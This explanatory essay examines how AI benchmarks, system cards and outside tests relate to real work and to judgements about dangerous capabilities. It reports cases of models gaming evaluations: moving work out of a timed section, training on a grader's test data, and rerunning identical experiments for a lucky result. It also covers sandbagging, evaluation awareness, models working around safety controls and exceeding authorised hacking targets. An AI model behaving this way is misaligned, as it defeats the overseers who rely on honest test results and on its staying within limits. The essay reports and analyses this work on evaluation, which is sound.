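The study also covered only three projects, and the maintainers were making hypothetical decisions. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again, so METR did not treat the result as evidence of a fundamental limit on the agents' ability. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write code that maintainers like better. But even with better agents, the automatic tests still wouldn't check everything a maintainer cares about.

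Accepted code still has to be turned into a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The 180% figure is the top of a range, so the gap is smaller for some kinds of AI use.

A gap of this size can arise when AI speeds up only part of a job. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The other 64%, which might be reviewing code, talking to customers and deciding what to build, takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original time, so a team can release about 30% more. A coding benchmark can therefore measure coding accurately and still be a bad guide to the whole team's output.

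Workers' impressions are an unreliable substitute for such measurements. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

### A chatbot with a patient

A team led by Andrew Bean compared chatbots' medical knowledge with how much the chatbots helped people who used them. About 1,300 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems written by doctors, then decided what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

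Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. The people using the models did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models had the relevant medical knowledge, but it was lost in their conversations with users. People left out important symptoms, and when a model suggested the right condition, they didn't always recognise it or include it in their answer.

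Bean's team also had another language model play the patient. These simulated conversations were more open-ended than exam questions, but they didn't predict how real people would fare. A simulated patient probably describes symptoms more fully and follows advice more readily than someone who is worried and knows little medicine.

The models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may be better at asking patients for information they have left out, but a higher score on medical questions wouldn't show that they are.

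### Three tests of professional and everyday work

Benchmark designers have tried to close some of these gaps. In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a collection of professional tasks. Experts wrote the tasks, which makes them closer to paid work than exam questions are. But Under30CEO points out that the prompt supplies all the information the model needs. In most jobs, finding the right information is a large part of the work.

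The research company SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026 as a replacement. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, made with 14 specialist partners. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to search about 2,000 files for the facts it needs.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12.0%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. On 26 November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had since reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

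SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail, so a score of 12% does not mean that AI can do 12% of the work in these fields, and it is weak evidence of how AI would handle routine work at a bank. The zeros also partly reflect the scoring rule. Models normally get full marks or none on each finance and law task, and Kan and colleagues switched to partial marks in one version of their ranking to get more information from these tasks.

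SemiAnalysis offers little evidence that GDPx predicts anything. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) were pleased that the test's ranking matched their own impression of the models. Later that month, many users praised Gemini 4 Neon, which GDPx ranked only sixth. Kan and colleagues concluded that the users weren't working on hard enough problems. That may be true, but if agreement with people's impressions counts in favour of a test, disagreement should count against it.

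ShellBench, released on 24 November, covers everyday tasks rather than specialist ones. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) describes 100 tasks based on more than 10 million user requests. The agent gets a short request and a workspace of emails, receipts, spreadsheets and chat logs. For the 90 tasks with a written rubric, the median request is 43 words long and the median workspace has 188 files (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). Most tasks contain a complication, such as an outdated record or a malicious instruction.

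GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. Sol cost about a sixth as much per attempt as Astra. The 12 models did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released six days earlier.

ShellBench's most useful addition is repeated attempts at each task. Over three attempts, GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of the tasks at least once but only 48.8% every time. If every task had been equally hard, with a 62.5% chance of success on each attempt, Astra would have completed about 95% at least once and 24% every time. Instead, it succeeded every time on about half of the tasks, failed every time on a quarter, and was inconsistent on the rest. Whether the agent completes a particular task therefore depends more on the task than on luck. Some of the inconsistency may come from the judge, which marked each run only once.

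The result also depends heavily on what the rubric requires. In a task about planning a dinner, 522 of 531 attempts (98%) chose the right restaurant, but only 152 (29%) passed. Most of the others failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the group's budget or timing. A user who just wants a good restaurant would call all 522 successful, but an accountant who has to trace every figure to a receipt might well prefer the stricter standard.

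UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that agents overlooked a school pick-up in 79.5% of attempts at one task and recommended duplicate or incorrect payments in 40.3% of attempts at another. About 10% of all attempts that otherwise got the right result broke at least one safety requirement, which a score based only on correct answers would miss.

The scaffold made little difference on average, with scores ranging from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, whose foundation helped build the test. But it made a large difference for some models. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a scaffold called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi and lost to it in Claude Code. The researchers didn't test the companies' consumer products, which run the models in other scaffolds.

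GDPx and ShellBench add context that GDPval left out. GDPx also has longer tasks, and ShellBench measures consistency more thoroughly. But all three are still benchmarks, and they leave out parts of real work, such as customers who change their minds halfway through a task and colleagues who have to use the result the next day.

### Do tests of an occupation predict better than general ones?

In a more direct test of whether closeness to the job matters, Wan and colleagues (2026) built benchmarks for particular occupations and checked whether these predicted models' GDPval scores better than general benchmarks did. Zhu reports that the occupational benchmarks predicted the scores at least as well as the general ones in most of the comparisons, which covered ten models.

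The comparisons used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how two tests rank the models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With ten models, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.988. About four such swaps lower it to 0.95, so a few close scores could change which benchmark appears to predict best. Ten models also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If they give 0.8, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

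The advantage is also probably small when general benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order. On the leaderboard Zhu studied, the rank correlation between benchmarks averaged 0.79, and the four benchmarks that imitate paid work correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

Wan and colleagues predicted performance on GDPval, which is itself a benchmark. Their result suggests that one test of an occupation is a good predictor of results on another test of that occupation. A firm that wants to know whether clients will accept an agent's reports still needs evidence about its own clients.

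### Breadth, openness or closeness?

Nobody has yet tested the same models in all three ways and then compared the results with their performance in a workplace. The evidence so far favours tests that resemble the job in how the work is done and judged, as well as in subject. SWE-bench used faults from real projects, but its automatic tests were a poor substitute for the maintainers' judgement. The medical questions covered the right illnesses, but the model answered them without interacting with a patient.

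An average score across a broad range of tests is a reasonable guide to which of two models is generally stronger, as the factor studies suggested. But the spread in OpenAI's success rates shows that it is a poor guide to whether either model is good enough for a given job.

Open-ended tests seem to help predict performance when the job is also open-ended. On METR's new tasks, AI showed weak judgement about what makes a useful evaluation, and Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers complain of a similar lack of "research taste". The open-ended test was a good guide there because researchers have to decide what is worth doing. For monitoring a training run, where an agent mostly has to notice when something has gone wrong, a closed test built from past failures might predict performance just as well and would cost much less to repeat.

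## Which kind of test suits which decision?

Banks and governments both rely on test results, but they can't tolerate the same mistakes. A bank that buys the second-best model loses a little money, whereas many people may die if a government wrongly concludes that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon.

Suppose a false alarm costs F and a missed danger costs M. If the danger is real with probability p, staying quiet costs pM on average and raising the alarm costs (1 − p)F. Raising the alarm is therefore better when

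p > F / (F + M).

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should raise the alarm once the probability of danger reaches 10%, or 50% if the two are equally bad.

### Ranking models

When ranking models, the worst mistake is to put them in the wrong order. Benchmarks suit this purpose because every model faces the same tasks, and there are enough tasks to average out luck. One example is Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery, a set of 1,829 published security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. That gap is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. But a model trained on more recent text may have read about more of the flaws, so part of the lead could come from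 memory.

Saturated benchmarks can hide a large lead. In spring 2026, some people thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this confusion arose partly because many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were nearly saturated, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at turning a flaw into a working attack. It also arose because some evaluators had tested an early version much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April.

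Evaluators also have to decide whether they are ranking a model or a product. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safety filters sent some of Fable 5's test questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. Some evaluators tried to score Fable 5 alone, which is right for comparing models but not for choosing a product.

### Warning early

For early warning, the worst error is raising the alarm too late, so one success in an open-ended test can be enough to justify a warning. After an agent published an app, Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the risk of automated spam without needing to know how often the agent would succeed again. They told the public four weeks later.

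Trends in average scores tend to give later warnings. In 2026 Anthropic began to track its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly to detect whether AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview acknowledges that this measure is retrospective. A jump in a new model's score reflects how the company built that model, including any help from earlier models, so it can't show what the new model will contribute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

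Google DeepMind tries to leave a margin by setting alert thresholds below the capability level it considers critical. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, and Google sped up its work on safeguards.

### Judging that a dangerous capability is absent

One genuine success proves that a capability exists, because the claim is only that some agent can do the task under some conditions. Evaluators still have to check that the success was genuine. Anthropic excluded runs from two tests of Mythos Preview for this reason. In one, the model raised its score by moving work out of the timed part of a program. In the other, it found the grader's test data and trained on it.

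It is much harder to show that a model can't do something. The claim covers every prompt, scaffold, tool and budget that anyone might try, and evaluators can try only a few. Some failures are also unrelated to the model's ability. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its software had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text even when they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests on an earlier model, and its conclusions did not change.

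A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a model that completes a task has shown it can do it, even if it knew it was being tested. But awareness of a test does undermine evidence of inability or good behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those of Claude Opus 5, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. Anthropic published these percentages but little about how the awareness changed the models' behaviour.

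A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks a capability when the test is more likely to detect that capability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If the test would reveal the capability 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If poor prompting reduces the detection rate to 40%, a failure lowers it only to about 38%. Repeating the test with the same poor prompts adds little, because every repetition has the same weakness.

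Evaluators who want a credible negative result therefore spend much of their effort helping the model succeed. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for biological and chemical risks with its safeguards removed, gave the model search and research tools, and rewrote prompts after studying failures. For automated tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from several versions of the model. Epoch AI points out that even this may not be enough if a model can improve with practice after release. In August, however, it reported that models had improved little or not at all after playing a long board game repeatedly.

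Evaluators can save effort by testing for an easier skill that a dangerous job requires. A model that lacks the skill can't do the job. Anthropic used a set of AI research tasks this way to rule out that a model could dramatically speed up AI research. But a pass shows only that the model has the easier skill. Mythos Preview cleared the thresholds equivalent to four and eight hours of human work on every task Anthropic still reported scores for, so the set could no longer rule anything out.

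### What replaced the saturated tests

Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". To assess the model's ability to do AI research, the company instead relied mainly on its employees' experience of using it. A senior official judged from this that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected these answers were too high but did not question the employees further. It also published examples of the model's poor work. In one, the model finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement.

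Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers had limited time, so the result is a lower bound on Mythos Preview's ability. The problem was unusually easy to check.

This evidence covers more of what researchers do than the old tasks did, but it is less objective. The 160 experiments show a weakness, yet a model with that weakness might still speed up research a great deal. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and it said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

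The negative finding on new biological weapons was easier to assess because Anthropic stated what result would have counted against it. More than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. A score of 4 from at least a third of them would have been a warning sign. None gave a 4, and the median score was 2.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses a similar mixture. One exercise paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked each team to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the three generalist teams' plans from the two specialist teams' plans. Anthropic still concluded that the model couldn't replace scarce experts in weapons development, citing its weak new ideas and poor judgement. The exercise is some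 evidence against that conclusion, but it is not conclusive because it involved only five teams and a defensive problem.

Anthropic was more open about the weaknesses of two other tests. It called a simulated influence campaign "inconclusive", because the test was saturated and its targets were not real people. It also plans to retire a DNA design test, partly because the automatic grader could reject valid designs and accept ones that wouldn't work.

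### The newest system cards

How Anthropic should act on the results in its November card for Mythos 5.2 depends heavily on which error it wants to avoid. One of its thresholds is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic estimated the pace at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of Anthropic's 100 recalculations, the figure was 2 or more. If we treat that as a 32% probability, then by the formula above Anthropic should act as though the model had crossed the threshold whenever a missed danger is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

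Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. One defence of this decision is that the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, the relevant figure would be about 1.7. But the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. thezvi also complains that Anthropic does not say what results in biology or hacking would have changed its mind.

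OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This makes it easier to see which tests affected the decision. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to rate "High" for AI self-improvement.

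A developer that assumes its model has a capability no longer has to prove the capability is absent, but it does have to establish whether its safeguards work. Anthropic does this for known biological and chemical weapons. It says it can't be sure that Mythos 5.1 has the relevant capability, but it applies the safeguards as though the model did.

### Approving a system for one use

Someone approving a system for a particular job has the most to lose by mistaking an impressive demonstration for reliability. They need many trials of the complete product under conditions close to those of the job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one way to get them, in which OpenAI simulated the model's deployment on records of its staff's use of Codex.

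Tests before approval can miss rare failures. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. A tester would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at a rate of 0.01%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a hacking test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement, but it does not rule out rare failures. Approval for a high-stakes use should therefore include monitoring and a way to withdraw the system.

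### Public rules and outside testers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to include open-ended testing when they evaluate models that may pose systemic risks, to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities. The code lists benchmarks only as one example of a suitable method, alongside red teaming (in which experts try to get harmful help from a model) and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Under the code, evaluators should also work as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic wrongdoer would.

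The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, including Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, before release. Its published approach from 2024 combined automated question sets, red teaming, trials with people and agent tasks.

Outside testers may need extensive access to reach a credible negative conclusion. METR spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic, using interviews and private data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

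### Broad questions with objective answers

Forecasting contests combine broad content with objective scoring. The questions may cover elections, prices, wars and scientific results. Forecasters can research them however they like, but their answers are probabilities, which are scored against the actual outcomes. The correct answers can't leak because nobody knows them when the forecasts are made.

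The forecasting site Metaculus compares two forecasters with a logarithmic score. If A gave probability a to what happened and B gave probability b, A's lead on that question is

100 × ln(a / b).

Suppose forecaster A gives an 80% chance of rain and forecaster B gives 70%. A scores 13 points more than B if it rains and 41 points fewer if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, A loses about 3 points on average by overstating the chance. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe.

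Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. On average, they gave the actual outcome about 0.3% more probability than the bots did, in relative terms. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, or about 22% more probability.

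A contest like this can show a large change but can't separate close rivals. If the lead typically varies by 30 points from question to question, it would take about 53,000 questions to distinguish a lead of 0.26 points from zero. Results also take months. Because the organisers choose questions with definite answers, a contest tests how well a system gathers and weighs evidence on many subjects, but not whether it can find a question worth asking.

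Similar tests can use laboratory data. For Anthropic, the company Dyno Therapeutics had models design RNA sequences and scored the sequences automatically on how well they would work. The data were unpublished, and 57 skilled people had already done the same task. Mythos Preview's average score was higher than at least three-quarters of theirs, but not higher than the best.

### Dividing a budget

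An evaluator with several decisions to make needs several kinds of test. A developer about to release a stronger model and an airline about to buy an AI agent to handle complaints might each divide a $100,000 testing budget roughly as follows.

| | Developer | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Broad benchmarks | $10,000 | $0 |
| Long open-ended tasks | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Attempts to bring out dangerous capabilities | $40,000 | $0 |
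| Repeated trials of the product in its intended use | $10,000 | $75,000 |
| Following up surprises | $10,000 | $15,000 |

The airline can use published benchmark scores to choose which models to try. The developer would run benchmarks on every version and use the results to decide where to look more closely. Anthropic similarly skips some expensive human trials for models that don't advance the state of the art. But a saturated benchmark can't show a jump in ability, so the developer should run some open-ended tasks regardless of the scores. Its $30,000 would cover the model credits for ten shadow evaluations.

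The choice of tests also affects what developers train for. Benchmarks reward short tasks with checkable answers, and Epoch AI warns that some developers may concentrate on a few popular subjects and neglect the rest. Open-ended demonstrations reward spectacular successes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) opens with feats such as three electronic devices designed from scratch and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. Forecasting contests reward accurate probabilities, although a bot might get these by copying betting-market odds. An airline's own trials reward following its policy.

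Tests for dangerous capabilities reverse the usual incentive. A low score lets a developer release its model with fewer restrictions, so the developer has a reason not to try hard to make the model succeed. This is a good reason to have outsiders run these tests, and to publish in advance which result would count as a warning.
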